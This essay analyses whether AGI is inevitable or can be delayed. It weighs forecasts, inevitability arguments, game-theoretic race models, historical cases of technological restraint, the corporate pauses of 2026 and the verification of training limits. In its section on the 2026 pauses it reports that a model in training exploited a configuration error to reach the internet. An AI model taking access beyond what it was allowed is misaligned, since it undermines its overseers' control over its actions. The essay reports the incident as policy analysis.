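Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is sensible, but a forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next change. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2030. They think there is a three-in-four chance that they will raise this to 70% within a year, and a one-in-four chance that they will cut it to 10%. Their average expected forecast is

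0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 10% = 55%

They should therefore say 55% now. FutureSearch's author admits to roughly this problem and reports already having a sense of which way the next revision will go.

When many forecasters revise their dates together, their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they follow the same model releases and read one another's work. FutureSearch links the revisions to whichever companies were attracting attention, first OpenAI with ChatGPT, then xAI, Meta and Google, then Anthropic. That explanation is too simple, since the AI Futures Project moved to later dates in December 2025 mostly because it corrected its model. But it is a good reason not to treat each revision as a new discovery about when AGI will arrive.

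### The cost of an undefined forecast

Benaich (2026), who invests in AI companies, makes predictions in his yearly survey of the field, *The State of AI Report 2026*, and later grades them. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, last year's ten predictions included two hits, five partial hits and three misses, and Benaich grades a prediction with several conditions on all of them. This is more accountability than most public forecasters accept. But the last of this year's nine predictions is just "AGI 2027", and it can't add to his record because, as Lee points out, it has no definition and so no conditions to grade.

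Benaich's prediction of AGI in 2027 doesn't define AGI, so readers can't tell what would make it false. Under a loose definition, it might have come true before Benaich published it, since more than a fifth of the researchers in Cybernews' October poll thought AGI already existed. But it would be one of the boldest forecasts anyone has made if AGI is defined as the panel defined it. The prediction also gives no probability, so it's unclear whether Benaich thinks AGI in 2027 is nearly certain or just more likely than not.

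Journalists then add what forecasts leave out. For example, etnet's *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」* told Hong Kong readers that the report predicts with extreme confidence that AI will surpass humans' broad intelligence in 2027.

Benaich could fix this by adding a test, a judge and a probability. For example, he could give a 30% chance that most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel will agree by the end of 2027 that AGI exists. Readers could then compare that with the panel's own figure of about 20% by 2039.

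## The case that AGI is inevitable

Someone who distrusts every forecast of AGI's date can still believe that it must arrive eventually. Sam Altman told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", a remark quoted in Garrison Lovely's newsletter *Obsolete*. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

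Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend this view most explicitly, in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where the water will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs, and their essay ends by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable".

At its strongest, the argument has five premises:

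1. Human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible.
2. A machine with general intelligence would be extremely valuable to companies and armies.
3. The means of building one get cheaper every year.
4. Many companies and states could try.
5. If one of them stops, another will carry on.

The conclusion is that somebody will build AGI, whatever any one of them decides.

The example of the brain supports only the weakest sense of "inevitable", that AGI is possible. The value of AGI, its falling cost and the number of contenders are reasons to expect it if nobody intervenes. Only the last premise bears on whether anyone could prevent AGI, and it concerns one party stopping alone, not everyone stopping together.

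### From possible to built

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposed that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He called this the technological completion conjecture.

He reasons that general progress makes neglected projects easier. If governments stopped funding AI for fifty years but engineers kept improving computers for films and weather forecasts, a small team might then be able to do work that takes a giant company today.

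Bostrom mentions two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be too difficult to reach however long people tried, or people might never develop some possible technology even though other research continued. A permanent ban on AGI in a world that kept doing other science would be an example of the second. So nobody can use the conjecture to prove that such a ban would fail, because the conjecture already assumes that it would.

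Bostrom says that someone can find the conjecture plausible without thinking it strictly true. He also notes that obtaining a capability doesn't mean using it, and that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen at a very different time or not at all. The conjecture is therefore a good reason to expect AGI in the very long run if research continues, but it doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive.

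Barnett and colleagues cite historical cases of simultaneous invention as evidence. In 1886, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of making aluminium. In 1876, lawyers for Elisha Gray and Alexander Graham Bell filed papers for a telephone on the same day. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such coincidences were the normal pattern in science.

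This is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had given up, the world would probably have had telephones at about the same time. But nobody was trying to stop both Bell and Gray, so the example doesn't show what happens when all the inventors agree to stop or a government makes them. Lists of inventions also leave out whatever people could have invented but never did.

Proponents also point out that societies with no contact developed similar technologies and institutions. After more than 10,000 years apart, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, money, street grids and professional armies. But the Spanish also had steel and guns. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small figurines but didn't build carts, probably because they had no large animals to pull them. Even if societies converge in the long run, they can adopt the same technology thousands of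 years apart.

In a rebuttal, the Cosmos Institute calls the belief in a fixed technological path "more akin to faith than law" and says it gives an excuse to people who choose to speed up harmful technologies. The excuse fails even if the path is fixed, because someone who brings a harm forward by ten years is responsible for the harm done in those ten years.

### Value, cost and the number of contenders

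The incentives to build AGI are easier to establish. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the policy research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that AI could be worth up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide. That estimate dates from 2023 and covers AI in general, so AGI could be worth more.

Barnett and colleagues argue that countries can give up a technology when something else does the job nearly as well, as coal and gas do in place of nuclear power. They think restraint fails when a technology brings a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else provides. They accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but say its benefits would take decades to appear.

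By that standard, how soon the benefits arrive matters as much as how large they are. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations will take decades to make full use of AI, a country that held back would fall behind slowly and have time to change its policy, though military uses could spread faster.

The value of AGI to its builder also depends on whether the builder can keep control of it. Lovely notes that Altman and the heads of the other leading AI companies consider human extinction a real possibility. A government that agreed with them would have to count that risk against AGI's value.

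Repeating what an AI company has already done is getting cheaper. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later. If algorithms keep becoming about three times as efficient each year, a result that costs $1 billion today will cost about $4 million in five years, even without cheaper chips. But the cost of the most advanced models has been rising, and nobody knows how much the first AGI will cost.

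When a family of models costs $10 billion, only a few organisations can compete, so relatively few would have to agree to stop. If costs fall enough for thousands to try, an agreement will be much harder to enforce. The falling cost is therefore a better argument against a permanent ban than against a pause in the next few years.

### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement of technologists who want AI and other technologies to advance as fast as possible. According to Obsolete, its manifesto says that "this engine cannot be stopped". The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* attributes the movement's appeal outside the AI industry to a fear that public worries about technology companies were threatening technology itself.

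The pseudonymous Beff, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, bases the e/acc movement's claims on thermodynamics. He argues that physical processes tend to produce arrangements of matter that capture more usable energy and turn it into entropy. Life does this, and intelligence and markets help it do so on a larger scale, so he concludes that futures with more and greater intelligence are more likely. He adds that central control is bound to fail because society is too complex for any authority to observe fully or model accurately.

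A general physical tendency, if there is one, doesn't guarantee that a particular machine will be built on a particular planet. The laws of thermodynamics also hold on Mars, where nobody has found life. Beff's point about complexity is more serious, but it applies mainly to steering an economy towards the best result. To forbid very large training runs, a government would have to find them, which could be hard, but it would not need an accurate model of society.

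Beff also concedes that people affect the outcome. He writes that over-regulation slows progress and urges his readers to help speed it up. His argument therefore supports, at most, the claim that AGI will arrive by default, and the economic incentives are stronger evidence for that claim.

### The race as a game

The developers' own argument is less cosmic. Lovely reports that people inside AI companies say that if they don't build AGI, someone else will, and less responsibly. Amodei made the same argument about countries in his January essay, saying that authoritarian states would carry on if democracies stopped. (He has since called for pacing development, so he evidently doesn't think its speed is beyond anyone's control.)

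Abraham and colleagues model this reasoning as a game between two countries. Each chooses either to develop AGI at a careful pace or to race by putting less effort into safety, without knowing the other's choice. A country that races alone is more likely to be first. If either races, both face the same expected harm from a possible disaster.

The illustrative numbers below show one country's result compared with what it would get if both countries held back. R is the expected loss from disaster.

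| What happens | From the race alone | With R = 2 | With R = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | +5 | +3 | −3 |
| Its rival races alone | −5 | −7 | −13 |
| Both race | 0 | −2 | −8 |

When R is 2, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Against a rival that holds back, racing gives 3 instead of 0, and against one that races, it gives −2 instead of −7. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries race and get −2 each, although each would get 0 if both held back.

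When R is 8, a country does better by holding back if its rival holds back (0 rather than −3) and by racing if its rival races (−8 rather than −13). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, meaning neither country gains by changing course alone.

The change comes at R = 5. In the RAND model, racing is always the better choice when

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

where *A* is the value of AGI to the country that gets it first, *B* its value to the other, *x* the chance that a careful country beats a racing one, and *c* the shared cost of disaster, called R above. The illustration fits *A* = 30, *B* = 10 and *x* = 0.25, which make the left-hand side 5.

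Even above that threshold, holding back gives a country a better expected result only if the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than 5/R. That chance must be above 62.5% if R = 8 and above 25% if R = 20. If R = 2, holding back is not worthwhile even if the rival is certain to do the same.

The countries also need to agree about the danger. If one thinks R is only 2, it will race whatever its rival does. The rival may think R is as high as 8, but if it expects the first country to race, its best choice is to race too.

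Countries face the real decision more than once, which can help them hold back. Abraham and colleagues consider a version in which AGI might arrive in any of many rounds. Each country can then promise to hold back until the other races, and to race from then on. Take R = 2 again and ignore what the countries earn before AGI arrives. A country that cheats gains 3 if AGI arrives in that round and loses 2 if it doesn't, because both will then race. Cheating is worthwhile only if AGI has more than a 40% chance of arriving in that round.

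A round lasts as long as it takes to discover cheating. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within a year. The agreement fails if discovery takes a year, but it can hold if discovery takes three months, because the chance of AGI arriving in each round is then only about 16%. This is true even though the danger is as low as in the prisoner's dilemma. This example assumes that racing doesn't bring AGI forward, which is doubtful, but it shows why Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on ways for countries to verify what their rivals are doing.

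The game leaves out companies and other countries. If five parties each had an independent 90% chance of keeping an agreement, there would be a 59% chance that all five kept it.

More fundamentally, the RAND model can't show that AGI is inevitable, because it assumes that exactly one country will develop it. In the model, "holding back" means developing AGI slowly and carefully. A total ban would be harder to sustain, because both countries would lose the benefits. With the same values for *A* and *B*, and if even careful development carried the full risk, a country that broke the ban alone would get 30 − R. The ban would be stable only if R were above 30, six times the level needed for a slowdown.

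### The argument that deterrence cannot hold

The Lowy Institute's *The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that mutually assured destruction kept the Cold War stable, but that nothing similar will restrain a race to AGI. The winner would gain supremacy and the loser would lose its sovereignty, so each side has a reason to launch an unsafe system before the other does, a situation the article calls the "suicide region". In its account, Washington and Beijing both understand the danger but fear a rival's victory more. It considers ignoring the risk the rational choice, because everyone shares the risk while only the winner gets the prize.

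Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, sets out the same idea mathematically. If the winner takes everything, the two sides' expected results are

first to deploy: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

second: −(1 − π)*D*

where π is the chance that the AGI is safe, *V* its value, *D* the cost of a disaster and *I* the cost of deployment. The disaster term is the same for both, so it cancels when a country compares being first with being second. Being first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however terrible the disaster.

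With π = 0.5, *D* = 100 and *I* = 1, each side prefers to be first once AGI is worth more than 2, but deploying it produces an expected gain only if it is worth more than 102. In the suicide region between those values, both sides are willing to deploy at an expected loss. Doubling *D*, the damage from a disaster, raises the upper limit to 202 and leaves the lower one at 2, so a worse disaster makes the region larger.

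In the two-country game, the risk cancels in the same way if the rival is certain to race. Holding back then yields −5 − R and racing yields −R, so racing is better by 5 whatever R is. But if the rival would hold back, holding back yields 0 and racing yields 5 − R, so racing is better only if R is less than 5. The Lowy Institute article is therefore right about countries that are each already sure that the other will race. Tan says explicitly that his model is about a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default.

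The article's claim that both governments understand the danger also weakens its conclusion. In the RAND model, restraint becomes stable when both countries believe the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. Mistrust could still keep them from holding back, but they could overcome it with better information about each other.

The cancellation also depends on the assumption that waiting makes no one safer. In Tan's comparison, if one side waits, the other deploys at that moment with the same chance of disaster. Suppose instead that waiting leads the rival to deploy a year later, when more safety research has raised π from 0.5 to 0.6. The expected loss from disaster falls from 50 to 40, and waiting is better unless AGI is worth more than 22. If a disaster would cost 200, waiting is better unless AGI is worth more than 42, so in this case a greater loss from disaster does discourage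 early deployment.

Another assumption is that the loser forfeits everything. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will provide neither a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons nor a perfect defence against them. If so, even a nuclear power that lost the race badly could deter an invasion. With stakes lowered in this way, so that the gain and loss from a one-sided race were 1 instead of 5, restraint could be stable even with R = 2.

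Karl Mueller, another contributor to that collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expected its rival's AGI to disarm it might still race to build its own, or attack the rival.

Tan's model is most useful for explaining why people who fear AI build it. If a developer thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, being first is worth an extra

*D* × (π_self − π_rival)

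If a disaster would do damage of *D* = 100, and one developer's AGI has a 60% chance of being safe while its rival's has 50%, then getting there first is worth 10 to the safer developer, even if the AGI would earn nothing. The worse the possible disaster, the stronger the reason to get there first. This is the reasoning behind "if we don't, someone else will", but two rivals who each claim to be the safer one can't both be right.

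Neither Tan nor the Lowy Institute article concludes that the race must continue. Tan shows that making developers liable for the risks they impose, or sharing the winner's gains, could remove the suicide region. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) objects that there is no world government to enforce such remedies. It proposes a voluntary scheme that would use money from the race to speed up safety research. Whether rivals would join is a political question that can't be settled mathematically.

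### Pressure without a date

Barnett and colleagues may be right that barriers only delay AGI, but the delay could be almost any length. If a ban has a 20% chance of collapsing each year, it has an even chance of collapsing within about three years. With a 2% yearly chance, that period is about 34 years, and with a 0.2% chance, about 350. AGI is equally "inevitable" in all three cases, because a ban with a constant yearly risk of collapse will eventually collapse.

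The yearly risk that a ban collapses need not stay constant. Jan Kulveit objects that the argument for a fixed technological path leaves out the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. If the risk were 2% a year in the first decade and halved each decade after that, the ban would have about a two-in-three chance of lasting forever. But cheaper chips and better algorithms raise the risk by increasing the number of people who could break a ban.

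The argument shows at most a strong pressure towards AGI. Preventing AGI would require everyone able to build it to hold back, even as building it became easier. That is a good reason to doubt that restraint will last by itself, but it doesn't prove that restraint must fail. The argument also gives no reason to expect AGI in 2028 rather than 2328.

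## The case that AGI can be delayed or declined

Most people who deny that AGI is inevitable accept that someone may build it eventually. In The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025), Garrison Lovely grants that nobody can rule it out if humanity lasts for many millennia. He objects to the claim that AGI is imminent and that resisting it is pointless. He thinks it matters a great deal whether AGI comes in five, 20 or 100 years, and that people have more control over the timing than AGI's promoters admit.

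In *On Inevitability*, Fernando Borretti (2026) suggests attaching a number of years to the word "inevitable". If AGI is "5-inevitable", nobody can stop it from arriving within five years. Without a number, he argues, people move from "this will happen someday" to "we may as well do it now", which is like reasoning that because you will die eventually, you might as well die today. He thinks AGI is not 5-inevitable and superintelligence is not 10-inevitable.

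### How believing in inevitability could bring AGI closer

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the belief that AI is inevitable to writers who treated technological progress as a law of nature. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had begun by extrapolating from coal production, predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge claimed to be more certain that machines would transform humanity than about how they would do it. Ten years later he added a reason based on human behaviour: people would stop at nothing to be first because there was so much to gain.

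Fisher and Severini argue that believing AGI is inevitable creates the competition that believers expect. An executive who thinks AGI will arrive whatever she does sees no benefit in holding back and a large one in being first. Her rivals see her spending and conclude that they must hurry too. In the RAND race game, a country benefits from holding back only if its rival is likely enough to do the same. A government that believes nobody can stop AGI will put that chance near zero, so it will race.

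The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thinks that talk of AGI lends AI "a veneer of inevitability" that keeps investors paying and gives governments an excuse not to regulate. It points to the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars, partly out of fear of falling behind Japan. The programme failed, which shows that fear of losing a race can lead to heavy spending without producing the technology.

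Companies would still race to build AGI if nobody believed it was inevitable, because they would still want the money it could bring. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute opposes the belief in inevitability and says in *Keep The Future Human* (2025) that it leaves people "disempowered". But he also explains that companies want AGI in particular because it could replace workers one for one. Wages make up a large part of a world economy of about $100 trillion, so even a fraction of them would be worth trillions a year.

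### Chips, factories and electricity

Borretti's main evidence against inevitability is that so few people can build the most advanced AI. "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" he asks. He counts two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars and hire the same small group of researchers from each other.

A rule that stopped only Borretti's two companies would be too narrow, because it would leave several others less than a year behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as writing that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that Chinese models seldom trail theirs by more than 6–12 months.

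Hardware production is more concentrated than AI development. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI, although Google and Amazon design their own. One company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced of these chips, mostly in Taiwan. To print the finest details, TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it sells a few dozen a year. The chips also need very fast memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it.

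If the American, Dutch, South Korean and Taiwanese governments agreed, they could halt most of the growth in the world's supply of AI chips. China makes its own AI chips without ASML's best machines. Its chips are fewer and less powerful, but its developers would slowly catch up if China did not join the agreement.

Large data centres are also hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each using about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, draws about 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use. Satellites can photograph the building, and the electricity company knows who is using the power.

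Lovely concludes that governments could enforce limits on AI training without watching every programmer. They could order cloud companies to halt large training runs that break the rules, and set the threshold for those rules high enough to affect only developers able to spend over $100 million on a single run.

Controls on new chips would not affect the millions already installed. Suppose developers' computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each triple every year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. If governments froze the supply of chips, effective compute would still triple each year through better algorithms. A ninefold increase would then take two years instead of one, so AGI that was two years away would be four years away. The delay would be longer if researchers could not improve algorithms as fast without more chips for experiments.

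Lovely also notes that enough computing power to train GPT-2 existed more than a decade before OpenAI trained it, and that nobody did so sooner because people did not know whether it was worth doing. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the gap for GPT-4 was only about two years. These gaps are good evidence that hardware alone does not decide when someone builds a system. But the doubt that made the GPT-2 gap so long has gone, because people now see how valuable advanced AI could be.

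### Human cloning and gene-edited babies

Dave Karpf recalls in *the myth of technological inevitability* that in 1998 the physicist Richard Seed declared human cloning inevitable and said that if he didn't do it, someone else would. Scientists in Edinburgh had cloned Dolly the sheep two years earlier, and President Clinton had responded with a moratorium on federal funding for human cloning. Almost three decades later, nobody is known to have cloned a person, although Lovely says it has been technically possible for over a decade.

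AI companies now make the same argument that clearly failed for cloning. Restraint on cloning held without a global treaty or inspectors, even though a cloning laboratory would be far easier to hide than a data centre.

But few people wanted clones. Nate Sharpe, in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, thinks the decision not to clone people was easy because of moral revulsion and because it would take decades to see how a cloned child turned out. A country that refuses to clone people loses nothing to one that does. AI already has paying customers and military uses, so a ban would have to overcome much stronger demand.

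Restraint on editing the genes of embryos failed once. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born later. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Lovely describes him as the only scientist to have genetically engineered humans.

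China punished him, which is some evidence against the idea that an authoritarian rival will always carry on when others stop, though China had little to gain from his experiment. The risk from that experiment also falls on three children, whereas a single developer who broke a ban on AGI could affect everyone, and a prison sentence afterwards might be no remedy.

### Biological and nuclear weapons

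Germ weapons had military value, so the agreement against them is a harder test of whether countries will give up a technology. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling them, came into force in 1975. Most countries have joined, and no state has openly used germ weapons in war since.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no system of inspection, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer and employed tens of thousands of people, some of them working on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Western governments suspected a programme, especially after an anthrax leak killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but its scale became clear only when a senior scientist defected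 in 1989.

The convention could survive well over a decade of cheating by one of its two most powerful signatories because a secret stock of anthrax doesn't end the ban for everyone else, whereas a secret AGI might. Sharpe adds that countries gave up little, since they had more effective weapons and germ weapons earned no money. A large training run would probably be easier to detect than Biopreparat's work, because it needs an unusual amount of electricity, while a germ weapons laboratory doesn't and looks much like one that makes vaccines. Inspectors could find the data centre, but they would still have to establish what it was doing.

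The forecasts about nuclear weapons most closely resemble today's claims about AGI. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Lovely reports that most of about three dozen nuclear programmes ended without a bomb, and he credits deliberate diplomacy such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Borretti points out that Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia once wanted the bomb.

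This refutes the claim that every country able to build a decisive weapon will do so. But diplomats were trying to limit how many countries had the bomb, and anyone who wants to prevent AGI has to keep the number of builders at zero. If 27 of 36 programmes ended, the rate of abandonment was 75%. If each of 36 AGI programmes had an independent 75% chance of ending, the chance that all of them would end is

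0.75³⁶ ≈ 0.00003

or about one in 31,000. Countries influence one another, so the true figure for a well-run treaty could be far higher. Still, a record that counts as a great success for non-proliferation would be a complete failure for a ban on AGI.

Lovely also quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who thinks it is uncertain when, or even whether, anyone would have built an atomic bomb if the United States had not done so during the Second World War. This can't be tested, but if he is right, the people best placed to decline a technology are those about to build the first one, and in AI that is a small group.

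Other agreements mostly redirected work. In the mid-1970s biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different species, wrote safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, and then resumed. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere moved testing underground. Sharpe lists both as examples of restraint but warns that many of the successful agreements were made between 1963 and 1975, when conditions for cooperation may have been unusually good.

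Lovely thinks AGI should be easier to give up than fossil fuels, which supply 82% of the world's energy, because nobody depends on a machine that doesn't exist. That is true of households, but investors already depend on AGI. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the largest such sale in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

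### The pauses of 2026

This year developers have held back work on their own models several times. On 20 September a model that OpenAI was training exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the announcement that training had resumed to 23 October. If the pause began on the day of the incident, it would have ended around 1 October, so either OpenAI waited three weeks to announce the restart or different kinds of work restarted at different times.

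OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, to allow more time to meet its safety requirements. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, only a few weeks after GPT-6.1 had been due, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

Anthropic has postponed an earlier stage, pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data. It has moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei says no incident prompted this. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, that more than 100 other employees are following,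 and that Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time.

Tech Trenches is unimpressed by Anthropic's delay in *Same Song, New Ticker*. It points out that no outsider saw the original date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of "more than a month". Products still came out on schedule, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Even so, Tech Trenches believes Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

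These events are evidence against the simplest claim of inevitability, that competition makes it impossible for any company to stop. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But the events are also consistent with the claim that if one company stops, another will continue. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the incident that led OpenAI to stop, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 while Anthropic was holding back its pretraining.

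If only one company stops, the first AGI is delayed by at most that company's lead over its nearest rival. If the leader is four weeks ahead and pauses for six, a rival reaches AGI four weeks after the leader would have. By the same reasoning, a permanent halt in the United States alone would delay AGI by 6–12 months, based on Amodei's estimate of how far China is behind. The delay might be somewhat longer, because Chinese developers would have no newer American models to learn from.

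Withholding a model from the public delays AGI even less, because a company can keep using it for research. Exame reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing whether to keep some future models inside the companies or to stop training more advanced ones. Only stopping training would slow the work that leads to AGI. Keeping models inside the companies could speed it up, if the companies gave researchers the chips that would have served customers.

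### What companies have promised

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei set out principles for a federal law, arguing that only a law can make every developer comply. The law would require developers to assess risks before each new training run and before release, and would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. He also wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help build the next one. For now, Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days, except for safety work.

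Anthropic's policy shows why he might want a law. In February the company dropped its pledge to halt development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The November delay was therefore voluntary. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and so pushes others to race, even if it also pushes them to adopt better safety practices.

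In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published within hours of Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. NDTV Profit reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control to it. They want developers to prove that their safeguards work before a model passes each of a series of thresholds. These thresholds would be based partly on how well the model predicts text. That measure is hard to dispute, but it would miss much of what models gain from reinforcement learning, so OpenAI would use it alongside other tests. In the same statement, Altman and Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

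Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, had made a similar argument on 22 November. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he criticised the "lazy" thinking of people in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe. The next day he wrote that "this path is not inevitable", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months.

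Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of what Wang wrote but noticed that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that a government should make it do so. In Common Dreams, he describes an alternative, which is to immediately stop training new frontier models and negotiate with China to make the halt international.

Wang's position is still a change. If the head of AI at one of the largest developers says publicly that the path is a choice, his rivals will find it harder to use "someone else will do it anyway" as an excuse. But he and OpenAI are talking about superintelligence, and a limit on superintelligence could leave developers free to build AGI next year.

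### What governments have done

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which goes further. It would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a department to oversee the technology. Sanders has called on the new Democratic majority in Congress to pass such measures.

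President Trump is an obstacle to delaying AGI. In late September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). He can veto a ban, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. He signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors with the heads of the main AI companies, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

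Borretti expects AI to be easier to regulate than other industries, because Western countries already make it hard to build a house or a nuclear power station, and because the AI companies have little political power. The AI Now Institute disagrees about the second point, arguing that the US government acted as the industry's "chief enabler" under both Biden and Trump. This autumn's events mostly support AI Now, though the White House would have less reason to refuse binding limits if the companies themselves lobbied hard for them.

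On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue between the two governments, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel lets each side warn the other but does not restrict what either may train. Borretti thinks more is possible, because if Americans can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese. His argument depends on both governments reaching that conclusion, and Trump's remarks suggest that the US government has not.

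The forecasters who expect AGI soonest accept that governments could delay it. The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecast that no government slows development, and it would not need that assumption if no government could. Its forecast for 2027 is therefore not evidence that a halt is impossible, though if the forecast is right, there is very little time to arrange one.

### Delay and permanent refusal

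Delaying AGI requires a few companies and governments to agree for a few months or years, while refusing it permanently requires everyone able to build it to hold back in every year that follows. The 2026 pauses show that single companies can delay for a short time. They provide little evidence about permanent refusal, since every company that paused intends to continue.

Better algorithms would gradually undermine a ban that controls only large training runs. Suppose that training an AGI today would take 100,000 chips three months. Someone with 5,000 hidden chips would need five years. If inspectors had a 5% chance of finding the site each month, it would have less than a 5% chance of staying hidden that long. But if algorithms tripled in efficiency each year, after three years the same training would need 27 times less computation. The 5,000 chips could then finish in about ten weeks, with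 an 89% chance of escaping detection.

A lasting halt would therefore have to slow research on algorithms too, or keep lowering the limit on the size of training runs until it restricted much ordinary use of AI. This research needs some computing power for experiments, but far less than a frontier training run, and much of the work is people thinking and writing code.

Verification is also difficult inside a known data centre. Sharpe expects it to be much harder than counting missile silos, because the same chips and data serve both harmless and dangerous purposes. Inspectors could look for signs of training by recording how chips communicate. Ordinary training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a small group can answer a customer's question. The difference is less clear in reinforcement learning, because a model in training spends much of its time producing answers,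 as it does for customers. Inspectors would probably need access to the software as well, which companies and armies would resist.

A treaty that relied on controlling chips would need a register of every advanced chip from the factory onward, inspections of large data centres, and protection for employees who report violations. The scale of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, became known through a defector. The treaty would also need a response to cheating that governments were willing to carry out, and something to offer countries that gave up the race. Lovely suggests sharing the benefits of existing AI widely. None of this requires new science, but countries have never run such a system for a technology as profitable as AI.

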